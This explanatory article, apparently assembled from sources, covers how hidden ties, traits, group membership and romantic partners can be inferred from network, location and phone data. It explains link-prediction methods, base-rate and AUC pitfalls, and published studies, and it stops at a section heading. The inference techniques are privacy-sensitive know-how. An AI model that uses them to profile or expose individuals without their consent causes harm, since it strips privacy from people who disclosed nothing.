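# Inferring hidden relationships and group membership from network data

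## What can a network reveal about someone who discloses nothing?

Network inference means estimating facts about a person from records of their connections, such as friend lists, phone logs or membership lists. Other people have usually supplied much of the information in these records, so a person who discloses nothing may still lose privacy through what others disclose.

Zheleva and Getoor's *To Join or Not to Join* (2009) gives an invented example of a user, Bob, whose profile is private but whose friendships are visible. A stranger cannot see Bob's country of origin, but three of his four friends (Chris, Emma and Fabio) state theirs publicly. The simplest model assigns Bob the most common country among these three friends, which is the one Chris and Emma share. This is wrong in the example, because Bob comes from the same country as Fabio.

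Inference from real networks can work much better than this. Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues (2010), in *You Are Who You Know*, collected the Facebook friendships of 1,220 undergraduates at Rice University and looked up each student's dormitory, major and year of entry in the university's directory. They gave an algorithm the friendships and the names of one fifth of the students in a single dormitory. The algorithm started with those students and repeatedly added whoever most increased the group's share of internal friendships relative to chance, stopping when no addition increased it. It found over 80% of the remaining residents, and over 95% of the students it picked lived there.

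### Why ties carry information

A network, or graph, is a set of people or accounts (nodes) and the recorded ties between them (edges), such as friendships, phone calls or shared club memberships. The record is almost always incomplete. Among the New Orleans Facebook profiles that Mislove and colleagues could open, 69% listed a high school and only 19% listed a current location. Models fill such gaps using two regularities in how people connect.

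A network can reveal undisclosed traits through homophily, the tendency of people to be connected to others like themselves. Mislove and colleagues measured it by dividing the share of ties that join two people with the same trait by the share expected if the trait were scattered at random. A ratio of 1 means no homophily. In New Orleans the ratio was 53.2 for high school, 2.87 for hometown and 1.86 for political views, so some traits show up in a friend list far more strongly than others.

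Homophily does not always come from preference. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, distinguish choice homophily, where people seek out others like themselves, from induced homophily, where circumstances bring similar people together. The Rice dormitories look like a case of induced homophily, because the university assigns students to them at random and students eat and socialise there for their whole degree. A model can guess a student's dormitory without information about which process produced the pattern.

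The other regularity is triadic closure, which means that two people with a common friend are more likely to know each other than two people without one. *Distribution-Free Models of Social Networks* (2020) says the usual reasons are that they are more likely to meet, they probably share interests, and they may feel some pressure to get along. It also shows the pattern in the internal email of the energy company Enron. It is harder to say how much of the pattern the common friend causes. In *The invisible handshake* (2025), Mosleh, Eckles and Rand tested this on X with accounts they controlled. When one of these accounts followed a stranger, the stranger was 35% more likely to follow back if the two had a visible mutual connection. This effect is much smaller than the closure seen in ordinary network data, so shared interests and settings must account for a good part of the difference.

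The two regularities also reinforce each other. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation, fitted to friendship and communication data, in which a small preference for similar people could grow into much stronger homophily because friends of friends were already disproportionately similar.

The homophily ratio is not a measure of exposure. At Rice, the ratio was higher for major (2.33) than for year of entry (1.97), yet the algorithm recovered year well and major hardly at all. The algorithm depended on dense clusters of friends, which a modest surplus of ties between similar people does not guarantee. Students in the same year formed such clusters, but students with the same major did not, partly because many chose their major only at the end of their second year.

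A network can reveal an attribute even when friends are barely more likely than chance to share it. Altenburger and Ugander found that this was true of gender in the Facebook networks of 97 American colleges. Predicting a user's gender by a vote among their friends worked badly, but a vote among friends of friends worked considerably better. Some people have friends mostly of one gender, whatever their own, so being on such a person's friend list is a clue to a user's gender even though that person's own gender is not. The information that exposes a user could therefore come from people they have never met.

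### Ties, traits and groups

Researchers try to recover three different things from a partial network, and the vocabulary for them is fairly settled.

- A **hidden tie** is a relationship that exists but does not appear in the data. Link prediction scores pairs of people by how likely they are to have one.
- A **hidden trait** is a fact about one person, such as a political view or a sexual orientation (the subject of a well-known student study of Facebook friendships). Attribute inference predicts it from the traits or behaviour of others and the ties between them.
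- **Hidden group membership** is the fact of belonging to some organisation, community or circle, whether or not it has a public name.

Zheleva and Getoor tried to infer the home countries of users of the photo-sharing site Flickr, treating half the profiles as private. Predicting each user's country by a vote among their friends was right 28.4% of the time, compared with 27.7% for guessing the most common country for everyone. The vote helped little because only about a quarter of ties joined people from the same country. A model that used interest groups instead was right 63.5% of the time. When restricted to groups whose members came mostly from one country, it was right 83.6% of the time, but it could make predictions for only about half of the private users. One useful group had an opaque name that turned out to be the title of a Mexican magazine, and joining it probably did not feel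 like disclosing a nationality.

A later survey, *Privacy in Social Networks* (Zheleva and Getoor, 2011), formally defines all three kinds of disclosure. In each definition, disclosure occurs when the fact is true and the adversary's model gives it a probability above some threshold, so a confident error about Bob does not count. That is sensible for measuring leaks, but it leaves out the harm to people whom a model labels wrongly, and there can be many of them. The definitions also leave out what Beigi and Liu (2018), in *Privacy in Social Media*, call identity disclosure, which is working out which real person is behind an anonymous record. In the three kinds defined here, the adversary already knows who the person is and is trying to infer a missing fact about them.

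Who can draw these inferences depends on who holds which part of the network. The platform is in the best position because it has every tie on the service, the fields that users hide from one another and the record of what they do there. *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (Kayes and Iamnitchi, 2015) points out that users typically give the platform full control of this data under terms that few of them understand.

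An outsider scraping data has less to work with, but in 2008 could still collect a lot. Mislove and colleagues gathered the Rice network in nine hours through the account of one author, a student there. In New Orleans, where anyone could join the regional network, they reached 90,269 users in five days. About 5% of users had hidden their friend lists and about 30% had hidden their profiles. Hiding a friend list is a weak defence because the user's name still appears on friends' lists. Kayes and Iamnitchi describe companies that harvest this kind of data and sell it to insurers, background-check agencies and credit-rating agencies.

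A state can scrape or buy the same material, and it can also demand records from phone companies and platforms. In an example from Zheleva and Getoor's survey, a phone record showing that an unknown caller rang a known organisation's number may be enough to identify the caller.

A platform may still be able to infer things about people after they leave. Researchers call what a platform can infer about a user who withheld something, or about a person who never joined, a shadow profile. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) gives the most quoted estimate. The researchers used the Twitter posts of 927 people and of the 15 accounts each mentioned most to calculate how often an ideal model could guess a person's next word. The posts of eight or nine contacts were about as useful for this as the person's own past posts. When the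 researchers extrapolated to many contacts, the highest possible accuracy was about 61% from the contacts alone and 64% with the person's own posts added, so a platform would keep roughly 95% of the achievable accuracy after the person left.

The 95% figure concerns a theoretical limit on guessing words, and no one in the study built a profile of anyone. Posts by randomly paired users, or by random users writing at about the same times, gave a limit of 51%, so most of the 61% comes from the regularities of English and the news of the day. Real ties add about ten points.

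### How often is a flag right?

When a model flags people as having a trait or belonging to a group, four easily confused quantities describe how well it does.

Recall is the share of true members that the model flags. The false alarm rate is the share of non-members that it flags anyway. Precision is the share of flagged people who really are members, which is what a flagged person, or anyone about to act on the flag, most needs to know. The base rate is the share of the whole population that belongs to the group. It is a property of the population and has nothing to do with how good the model is, but precision depends on it heavily:

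precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

If 20 of 1,000 people belong to a group, a model with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would flag 16 of the 20 members and 98 of the 980 non-members. Of those 114 flags, 16 would be correct, a precision of about 14%.

The same model does very differently in other populations:

| Members per 1,000 people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
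|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 100 | under 2% |

In the 20-member case, a flagged person is seven times as likely to be a member as someone picked at random. That may be enough for an advertiser, who loses little by showing the wrong advert, but it is a poor basis for an arrest.

Accuracy, the share of all people the model classifies correctly, almost completely hides the problem. The model above is right about 898 people in 1,000, but a model that flagged nobody would be right about 980. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) warns against accuracy because, when true cases are rare, always answering "no" gives a nearly perfect score.

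Many studies instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In a small example in *Discriminating abilities of threshold-free evaluation metrics in link prediction* (2022), a true missing tie scored higher than a non-existent one in 19 of 24 comparisons, for an AUC of about 0.79.

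A model that answers "no" to everyone gets an AUC of only 0.5, the same as guessing, so AUC does not reward that strategy. But AUC also ignores how rare members are. In the example of 1,000 people, pairing each of the 20 members with each of the 980 non-members gives 19,600 pairs. Only the member is flagged in 14,112 pairs, only the non-member in 392, and the remaining 5,096 are ties that count half. The AUC is 0.85, which would look like a good result in many papers, yet 86% of the flags are wrong. Each comparison sets one member against one non-member, as though the two were equally common, but the population has 49 non-members for every member. Flagging a tenth of the non-members therefore produces 98 false flags, compared with 16 correct ones.

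AUC does not change with the base rate. The model in the table has an AUC of 0.85 in all four rows, while its precision ranges from 89% to under 2%. An AUC measured on equal numbers of members and non-members therefore gives little information about how a model would perform on the general public.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, favour plotting precision against recall rather than using the ROC curve when true cases are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common view that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally a better summary than the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which at least means the same thing in every population. Neither area is enough to judge a particular use, which requires knowing the precision at the threshold actually used, at a realistic base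 rate.

The Rice result was good by that standard. Each dormitory held about one undergraduate in nine, so precision above 95% implies a false alarm rate of around half a percent. Dormitory membership was easy to infer, though, because few traits cluster so tightly.

Hidden ties are at the other extreme, because the candidates are pairs of people and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. *Limitations and Alternatives for the Evaluation of Large-scale Link Prediction* (2016) gives the example of a network with 100,000 missing ties to find and some 9,999 million pairs that have no tie. Even a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about ten million wrong flags, so if a model found every missing tie, less than 1% of its flags would be correct.

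## How does a model predict a tie that nobody recorded?

Link prediction scores pairs of nodes in an incomplete network and ranks them by score to guess which unrecorded ties exist. Older methods compute the score with a fixed formula, while newer ones learn how to compute it from the recorded ties.

*The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2004) popularised the problem. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg built co-authorship networks from papers that physicists had posted to five sections of a preprint server between 1994 and 1996. They tried to predict which pairs of active authors who had not written together in that period would do so in the next three years. If 1,150 new pairs appeared in a section, each method got 1,150 guesses. They were mainly interested in future ties, but they noted that the same approach could suggest that two people already work together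 even though nobody has seen them do it. The same formulas apply because the input in both cases is a network and a pair with no recorded tie.

### Scores that count shared friends

The simplest score is **common neighbours**, the number of people tied to both members of the pair. It applies triadic closure directly.

Two refinements give more weight to shared friends who have fewer ties. **Adamic-Adar** adds up 1/log(k) over the shared friends, where k is the number of ties each friend has. Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar devised it in 2003 to judge whether two personal home pages were related, counting rare shared features for more than common ones. **Resource allocation** adds up 1/k instead. In *Predicting Missing Links via Local Information*, Zhou, Lü and Zhang (2009) explain it by imagining that each shared friend has one unit of something and splits it equally among everyone they know.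 The score is the total that one of the two people receives from their shared friends.

Take two people with three common friends, who have 3, 10 and 100 ties. Using natural logarithms, the friends contribute as follows:

| Common friend | Common neighbours | Adamic-Adar | Resource allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has 3 ties | 1 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Has 10 ties | 1 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Has 100 ties | 1 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
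| Score for the pair | 3 | 1.56 | 0.44 |

The friend with three ties accounts for more than half of the Adamic-Adar score and three quarters of the resource allocation score. If another pair had three common friends with 100 ties each, its common neighbours score would also be 3, but its Adamic-Adar score would be only 0.65 and its resource allocation score only 0.03.

A mutual friend with few ties is stronger evidence that two people are connected, because fewer pairs of people share that friend. Someone with 3 ties has only 3 pairs of friends, but someone with 100 ties has 4,950, and most of those pairs have probably never met. Sarkar, Chakrabarti and Moore make the same point about academic papers in *Theoretical Justification of Popular Link Prediction Heuristics*. If two papers both cite an introductory textbook that 5,000 others cite, that is weak evidence that they are about similar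 things. It is much stronger evidence if both cite a specialised article that only 30 others cite.

One model places everyone in an imaginary space where people who are close together form ties. Popular people have a longer reach, so their friends can be far from them and from one another. Two people who share a friend are therefore at most twice that friend's reach apart, and this maximum is smaller when the friend has few ties.

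This explains why the weight should fall as the number of ties rises, but not how fast. Shi and Meyer (2026), in *Why Weighting Matters*, derived a rate from a related model in which both popularity and similarity affect who forms ties. They grouped common friends by number of ties, treated each group as a separate, noisy estimate of how similar the two people are, and looked for the combination with the least noise. For friends with many ties, the best weight approaches 1/k, the weight used in resource allocation. The proof holds only for their stylised model, but results on real networks are mostly consistent with it. On a Harvard network, average precision (precision averaged down the ranked list) was 11.1% for common neighbours, 12.3% for Adamic-Adar and 15.5% for resource allocation. Adamic-Adar was slightly ahead of resource allocation on two of their five networks.

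All three scores use only the ties immediately around a pair, so they are quick to compute. Researchers still use them as a baseline, and *Missing Links in Public Email and Covert Networks* (2026) does so for covert networks. Because the scores depend only on nearby ties, people can also lower their own scores by changing a few ties, as *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms* (Waniek, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) showed.

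On the physics networks, these scores were far better than chance but still usually wrong. In condensed-matter physics, a random guess at a new pair of co-authors was right 0.15% of the time. Adamic-Adar was right on 92 of its 1,150 guesses, or 8%, about 55 times the random rate.

How far a score beats chance depends heavily on who is in the network. Common neighbours beat chance by a factor of 18 to 47 within single fields of physics, by 71 when Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg merged the five fields, and by 147 on a broad collection of scientific papers. Within two theoretical computer science conferences, the factor was only about 6. In a mixed population, a score does well just by guessing pairs from the same field. Predicting who will collaborate is much harder within one close community, where almost anyone could work with anyone.

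### Learned models

One way to use machine learning is to compute several simple scores for each pair and train a model to combine them. Budur, Lee and Kong (2015) did this in *Structural Analysis of Criminal Network and Predicting Hidden Links using Machine Learning* with a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

Another approach learns a description of each person instead of using hand-made scores. This description, called a node embedding, is a list of numbers, chosen so that people in similar parts of the network have similar lists. *Evaluating link prediction* (Kalyani I, Mathi and Sett, 2025) describes two popular methods, DeepWalk and node2vec. DeepWalk takes many short random walks through the network, moving from friend to friend, and adjusts each person's list so that it predicts well who appears near them on the walks. Node2vec does the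 same but steers the walks to stay close to the starting point or go further out. A separate classifier then combines two people's lists, for instance by multiplying them entry by entry, and estimates whether the pair has a tie.

Each of these embeddings is a list of numbers for one person in one version of the network, so, according to *DLS* (2026), the methods cannot handle someone new without complete retraining. A graph neural network (GNN) instead learns a rule for building the list from a person's neighbours, and can apply that rule to people who were absent during training.

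Training a GNN to predict ties goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher hides some of the known ties, often a tenth, and keeps them for the final test. The remaining ties serve as positive examples, and random pairs without a tie serve as negative ones.
2. Each person starts with a list of features, such as profile fields or an embedding. The model mixes each person's list with an average of their neighbours' lists, using adjustable weights. Doing this twice brings in information from friends of friends.
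3. The model scores each training pair by comparing the two lists. The simplest way is to multiply matching entries and add up the results.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that real ties score higher and the negative examples score lower. Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times.
5. The finished model scores the hidden ties against pairs that have no tie.

Mixing in friends' features can raise the score of two people who share no features themselves, as a small invented example shows. Suppose the only features are whether someone plays chess and whether they sing in a choir. Anna only plays chess, so her list is (1, 0). Ben only sings, so his is (0, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives them a score of 0. Anna has three friends, with lists (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), which average to (0.67, 0.67). Ben has two, with (1, 0) and (1, 1), which average to (1, 0.5). If the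 rule takes half from the person and half from the friends' average, Anna's list becomes (0.83, 0.33), Ben's becomes (0.5, 0.75), and their score rises to 0.67. A real model uses hundreds of entries and learns how much to take from the person and how much from the friends.

Because the basic model builds Anna's list and Ben's list separately, it can give a high score to two people in similar but unconnected circles who share no friends. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Li, Shomer and colleagues, 2023) describes newer models that address this weakness by adding information about the pair itself, such as its common neighbours, which the old score used.

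### How much does learning add?

Li and colleagues tuned simple scores, embeddings and GNNs in the same way and compared them on seven networks. In their harder test, the model had to rank each hidden tie against 500 plausible pairs with no tie. They measured success by the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the true tie always comes first and 10% if it always comes tenth. These are four of the results:

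| Network | Best simple score | Best learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Citations between papers (Citeseer) | 11.2% | 28.7% |
| Citations between papers (ogbl-citation2) | 17.8% | 23.4% |
| Associations between proteins (ogbl-ppa) | 28.3% | 35.1% |
| Co-authorship between scientists (ogbl-collab) | 6.3% | 6.4% |

Learning added most on Citeseer, where the model also had useful information about each paper. A plain neural network that used this information without passing it along ties scored 22.6%, twice the best simple score. Learning added almost nothing on the co-authorship network, the only one of the four networks whose nodes are people.

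Later work has improved on that last figure. *TGSBM* (2026) reached 7.8% on the same network under the same kind of test, and *Mixture of Link Predictors on Graphs* (2024), which trains a model to weight several predictors, reached 15.1%. The 15.1% result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points.

*Can LLMs Predict Academic Collaboration?* (2026) also found little reason to prefer learned embeddings on co-authorship data. Adamic-Adar had the highest AUC in each of three periods spanning two decades. Resource allocation was a close second, and node2vec came within 0.008 of Adamic-Adar in two of the periods. A large language model beat every simple score on a separate test, in which half of the 500 pairs in each period were real new collaborations. At predicting which existing collaborations would continue, it scored about the same as Adamic-Adar (0.687 against 0.684)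 and slightly below resource allocation (0.706).

The gain from learning seems to depend mainly on what data the observer has besides the ties. A platform with profiles, posts and activity logs has plenty for a GNN to learn from. Someone with only a list of who called whom may do nearly as well with a formula from 2009.

### Why sparse networks are hard

Most pairs of people in a network have no tie, so even a model with a low false alarm rate can make mostly wrong predictions. Suppose 1,000 people have ten ties each on average, and 500 of their 5,000 ties are missing from the record. A model with 80% recall finds 400 of the missing ties. But 494,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs have no tie, and with a false alarm rate of 1% the model also flags about 4,945 of those. Only 400 of its 5,345 flags are right, a precision of 7.5%.

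This is a good model by the standards of the field. A flagged pair is about 74 times as likely to have a hidden tie as a random pair with no recorded tie. But for half of its flags to be right at the same recall, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%, one-twelfth of its current rate.

Precision is lower in larger networks because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of ties. With 10,000 people and still ten ties each, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of 0.8%.

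Too many pairs of people can share a friend for that alone to identify the missing ties. With 500 ties missing, people in the smaller network have nine recorded ties on average. If everyone had exactly nine, each person could have up to 72 friends of friends, so as many as 36,000 pairs could share a friend. Even if all 500 missing ties were among those pairs, a model that flagged every pair could be right as little as 1.4% of the time.

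Many real ties join people who have no neighbour in common. In the five co-authorship networks that Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg studied, between 71% and 83% of new collaborations were between scientists with no common co-author. In condensed-matter physics, only 190 of the 1,150 new pairs had one, so a method that depends on common neighbours could have found at most 17% of them, however well it weighted the evidence.

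Sparse networks also leave huge numbers of pairs with the same score. Zhou and colleagues tested a map of 5,022 internet routers, in which 99.59% of pairs had no common neighbour and therefore scored zero. Of the rest, 91% scored 1. Because so many scores were equal, the AUC was only 0.56. Also counting three-step paths, with a very small weight, raised it to 0.63.

Longer paths can help when shared friends are missing, but they are weaker evidence because almost everyone is connected to almost everyone else by a short chain. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg give the example of the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, who is three co-authorship steps from the mathematician Paul Erdős, as close as most mathematicians are.

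### Why test results look better than this

Published results often look much better than 7.5% precision because the usual test is much easier than the real task. *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which the researcher hides a random share of the known ties, draws an equal number of random pairs that have no tie, scores both sets and reports the AUC.

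Real networks have far more non-ties than ties. Budur and colleagues used a balanced sample, with one non-tie for every tie, for a network of 1.4 million people and organisations with 3.8 million ties. Those nodes form about a trillion pairs, so the full network had roughly 267,000 non-ties for every tie. Balancing the sample was sensible, because a model trained mostly on non-ties tends to predict no tie for every pair, but the test cannot show how many false alarms the model would raise in use.

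Random non-ties are also too easy, because two people picked at random from a large network usually have nothing to do with each other. Li and colleagues found that almost none of the random non-ties in three large benchmark networks had a common neighbour, so a model could reject them without learning anything subtle. In practice the difficult cases are people who share acquaintances but do not know each other.

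When Li and colleagues replaced the random test non-ties with plausible ones, the best mean reciprocal rank on ogbl-citation2 fell from just under 90% to slightly over 20%. The ranking of the methods also changed, with simple scores, embeddings and basic GNNs taking 10 of the top-three places across the networks, up from 5. Some of the apparent progress of the more complicated models had come from easy tests.

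Aiyappa and colleagues found a less obvious flaw in random sampling. Someone with 100 ties appears 100 times in a list of ties, so a randomly hidden tie is likely to involve popular people. A random non-tie is less likely to, because everyone has the same chance of being drawn. A model can therefore use popularity alone to distinguish hidden ties from non-ties.

A score that just multiplies the two people's numbers of ties, and ignores who their friends are, had an average AUC of 0.83 across 90 networks. It ranked 13th of 26 methods, ahead of half of the more sophisticated ones. Its AUC rises as the numbers of ties become more unequal. If the logarithms of those numbers follow a bell curve with spread σ (a log-normal distribution), the AUC is the share of a standard bell curve below σ, which is 0.84 when σ = 1.

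They then drew the non-ties so that popular people appeared in them as often as in the ties. The popularity score fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing, and ranked last. Some learned methods rose, including one standard GNN from 14th to 2nd and node2vec from 17th to 5th. The usual test had overrated methods that rely on popularity and underrated some that had picked up real structure. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026) applied the same correction to eight networks and found that its methods still beat a score based only on numbers of ties, but some of the other gains disappeared.

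Hiding ties at random causes a different problem, because the ties missing from real records are not a random sample. Kalyani I and colleagues had dates for the ties in nine networks, so they could compare the usual test, predicting randomly hidden ties, with predicting ties that formed later. Most methods did better on the later ties. But in seven of the nine networks, the methods' ranking on one test was almost unrelated to their ranking on the other, so the best method for recovering randomly hidden ties may be a poor choice for predicting new ones.

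Ties that people conceal on purpose are probably harder to predict than ties hidden at random. Hiding a tie at random usually leaves the shared friends around it in place, and these scores rely on shared friends. Someone keeping a relationship secret may also hide the mutual friends, and a model has no data on a person who is missing from the record altogether. Good test results on randomly hidden ties are therefore weak evidence that a model would find concealed ties or missing people.

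Reporting the AUC makes all of this look even better, because the AUC ignores how rare real ties are. In the protein network, Li and colleagues ranked pairs by the length of the shortest path between them and got an AUC above 99%, yet none of the hidden ties made it into the top 100 when ranked against the non-ties. Path length separates nearby pairs from distant ones very well, but it cannot distinguish among the vast number of pairs that are two steps apart.

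A stricter test is to rank every pair without a recorded tie, take as many top guesses as there are hidden ties, and count how many are right. *Hyperbolic Graph Embedders for Link Prediction and Topology Reconstruction* (2026) uses this measure, which is essentially the one Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg started with. The best of Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg's methods got about 16% of its guesses right, in a field with only 486 active authors.

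## Which real relationships have been uncovered from other people's data?

Researchers have recovered friendships and marriages from address books, photo locations, phone logs and friend lists. They needed a record of true ties in each study to check their guesses. Most studies used the connections people had declared on a social platform, which only partly match their real relationships.

### People who never joined

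Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) asked in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* whether a platform could infer that two people know each other when neither has an account. A platform learns about non-members when its members upload their address books. At the time, Facebook asked new members for their email password so that it could read all their contacts.

The researchers could not get data like this, so they simulated it. They took the Facebook friendships of students at five American universities and treated each network as all the social ties in a community. They labelled some students as members of a platform and the rest as non-members, and hid every tie between two non-members. Nobody knows exactly how people come to join a platform, so they tried five models of joining, from friends recruiting friends to everyone joining independently. The choice of model usually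 made little difference.

For each pair of non-members with a member friend in common, the researchers measured features such as the number of shared friends and the number of ties among the members who knew either person. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to identify which pairs were friends at four universities, then used it to predict friendships at a fifth. This is a fairer test than training and testing on the same network, because a platform has no list of true ties between its non-members to train on.

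Heidelberg University's *What Online Social Networks May Know about Non-members* (2012) reports that about 40% of the predicted friendships were real. That is 20 times better than guessing, so roughly one candidate pair in 50 must have been friends. The researchers predicted as many friendships as actually existed, choosing the highest-ranked pairs, so precision and recall were equal. A platform in this position would find about two in five friendships, and about three in five of the pairs it flagged would not be friends.

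These "non-members" were all on Facebook, and people who actually stay off it may have different social circles. Training on one university's data also did not always help with predictions at another. Caltech was hard to predict from any of the other four. It was the smallest network, its students had about half as many friends on average, and their friends were much more likely to know one another.

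An address book can also reveal how its owner knows a contact. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app that passed data from 465 volunteers' phones to a large language model. They kept each contact's organisation field because people often use it to note how they met someone, as in "John Smith, Tinder". The model often made accurate and invasive inferences about the volunteers and about people in their social circles, who had not agreed to take part.

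### Being in the same place

Friends spend time together, so records of where people have been partly reveal who their friends are. David Crandall, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested this in 2010 with 38 million photos that about half a million people had posted on Flickr. They divided the world into squares roughly 100 km across and counted the squares in which two people had taken photos within a day of each other. They treated two people as friends if they were contacts on Flickr.

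A pair with two such coincidences had about a 1% chance of being contacts, around 100 times the rate for a random pair. The chance rose to about 5% with three coincidences, according to Gizmodo, and about 60% with five. Cornell University's press release, *Not-so-confidential confidantes* (2010), describes three as enough to predict a tie "with high probability", which is an overstatement if 19 of every 20 such pairs are not contacts.

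A simple model from the same research explains the steep rise. Suppose there are 7,500 people, each with exactly one friend, and 100 places. Each day, friends go somewhere together with probability 5% and otherwise choose places independently. Two strangers are in the same place on 1% of days, and two friends on 5% + (95% × 1%) = 5.95% of days. Each coincidence therefore multiplies the odds of friendship by 5.95. The odds for a random pair start at 1 to 7,498, so if two people coincide on every day observed, the chance that they are friends is:

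| Days observed, all in the same place | Chance that they are friends |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 86% |

A day apart lowers the odds by only 5%, because even friends are usually apart. The researchers could choose the model's numbers, so its resemblance to the Flickr results is weak evidence that the model is right. The model still shows how a few coincidences can outweigh a very low base rate.

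Photographers might also become Flickr contacts because they noticed each other's pictures of the same place. To guard against this, the researchers compared photos posted after a certain date only with contacts made before it. They also controlled for friends uploading the same photos. Crowds are harder to control for, since thousands of strangers may photograph the same concert.

Pham, Shahabi and Liu (2013), in *EBM*, addressed the problem of crowds using check-ins on Gowalla, an app on which users announced where they were. Two people who study in the same library every day may never have spoken, so the researchers scored how widely a pair's meetings were spread across places. Five meetings in five places score 5, while five in one place score 1. This score identified friends with 96.5% precision, but recall was low because most people checked in too rarely. Giving more weight to meetings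 in uncrowded places raised recall by a factor of 1.8.

Methods that count meetings cannot assess two people who never appear in the same place, which was true of more than half the pairs of Instagram users that Backes, Pang and colleagues (2017) studied in *walk2friends*. They applied a method like DeepWalk to a network of users and the places where they had checked in. It gives two users similar lists of numbers if they go to places that the same other people visit, even if the two never go to the same place. Comparing these lists predicted friendships with an AUC of 0.8, without any known friendships to learn from, and worked for users with as few as five check-ins. If the method were applied to every pair of users in a city, though, most of the pairs it flagged as friends would not be friends.

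These results matter because many people hide their friend lists but leave their locations public, for example in check-ins. Backes and colleagues cite a finding that the share of New York Facebook users who hid their friend lists rose from 17.2% in 2010 to 56.2% in 2011.

Newer models have improved modestly on these results. *TraXion* (Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) first trained a model to detect visits with an altered place or time and to identify a person from their visits. For each visit, the model also takes account of other people who were at the same place at about the same time. It beat its rivals on all nine measures of tie prediction on Foursquare and Gowalla, raising average precision by 0.021 to 0.065 over the best of them.

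Location data from phones is denser than check-ins, but it does not show what people were doing together. *Disaster-induced behavioral change restructures social networks toward bonding ties* (2026) counted a meeting whenever two phones stopped within 30 metres of the same place for at least five overlapping minutes. It excluded places near each person's home and work, where neighbours and colleagues would be close to each other anyway. It still treats the meetings as opportunities for interaction, not as friendships.

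### Phone records

Nathan Eagle, Sandy Pentland and David Lazer (2009) tracked the number of calls between phones and how near the phones were to each other. Northeastern University reported that they could tell from these patterns how close a friendship was. Proximity data needs some filtering first, and Sekara and Lehmann (2014), in *The Strength of Friendship Ties in Proximity Sensor Data*, used the strength of the Bluetooth signal between phones to do this. Pairs with a weak signal were less likely to be friends online or to be near each other again later.

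Telephone metadata records which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* disputes the common defense of mass surveillance that collecting metadata is therefore less invasive, partly because machine learning is good at finding patterns that reveal sensitive content. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell made the same case in 2016 with a study of sensitive facts inferred from phone metadata. For instance, a clinic's number can indicate what it treats, so a series of calls to it may reveal almost as much as the conversations would.

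### Romantic partners

Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013), in *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, tried to identify a person's partner from their friend list. They studied about 1.3 million randomly chosen Facebook users who were at least 20 years old, had between 50 and 2,000 friends, and had named a partner on their profile. They hid the partner's name and used only the user's friends and the ties among those friends.

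Choosing the friend with the most mutual friends correctly identified a user's romantic partner only 24.7% of the time. Colleagues and former classmates form large groups in which everyone knows each other, so a colleague can share more friends with a user than their partner does. But a partner tends to know a few people from each part of the user's life.

Backstrom and Kleinberg's measure, **dispersion**, counts the pairs of mutual friends who do not know each other and have no friend in common within the user's network other than the user and the possible partner.

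Suppose Dana shares six friends with her colleague Eli, who all know one another from work. None of the pairs counts, so the dispersion is 0. She shares only four friends with her husband, Farid: her sister, a colleague, a neighbour and a friend from school. If these four are unconnected, all six pairs count, so the dispersion is 6. Ranking by dispersion therefore puts Farid above Eli, even though Dana shares more friends with Eli.

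Dividing dispersion by the number of mutual friends identified the partner 48.0% of the time. A version that also gives more weight to mutual friends who themselves score highly reached 50.6%. The table shows how often this version and three simpler methods ranked the true partner first.

| User's status | Most mutual friends | Highest dispersion | Most photos together | Profile the user viewed most |
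|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.7% | 50.6% | 41.5% | 30.1% |
| Married | 32.1% | 60.7% | 44.9% | 21.0% |
| Engaged | 17.9% | 44.6% | 44.2% | 39.1% |
| In a relationship | 13.2% | 34.4% | 34.7% | 44.1% |

A model that combined 120 measures of network structure and activity correctly identified a person's partner 70.5% of the time. This accuracy is far higher than in ordinary link prediction, partly because the candidates are only a few hundred friends and the researchers already know that one of them is the partner.

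The network helped much less in working out whether someone had a partner at all. In a separate sample, guessing that everyone was in a relationship was right 59.8% of the time. Network measures raised this only to 61.6%, while age, gender, country and time on the site raised it to 67.9%. Single people also have friends, often family members, who know people from several parts of their lives. Someone who leaves their relationship status blank therefore keeps more private than someone who gives the status but hides their partner's name.

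Users "in a relationship" were also considerably more likely to list themselves as single within 60 days if their partner had a low dispersion score.

### When friend suggestions expose a tie

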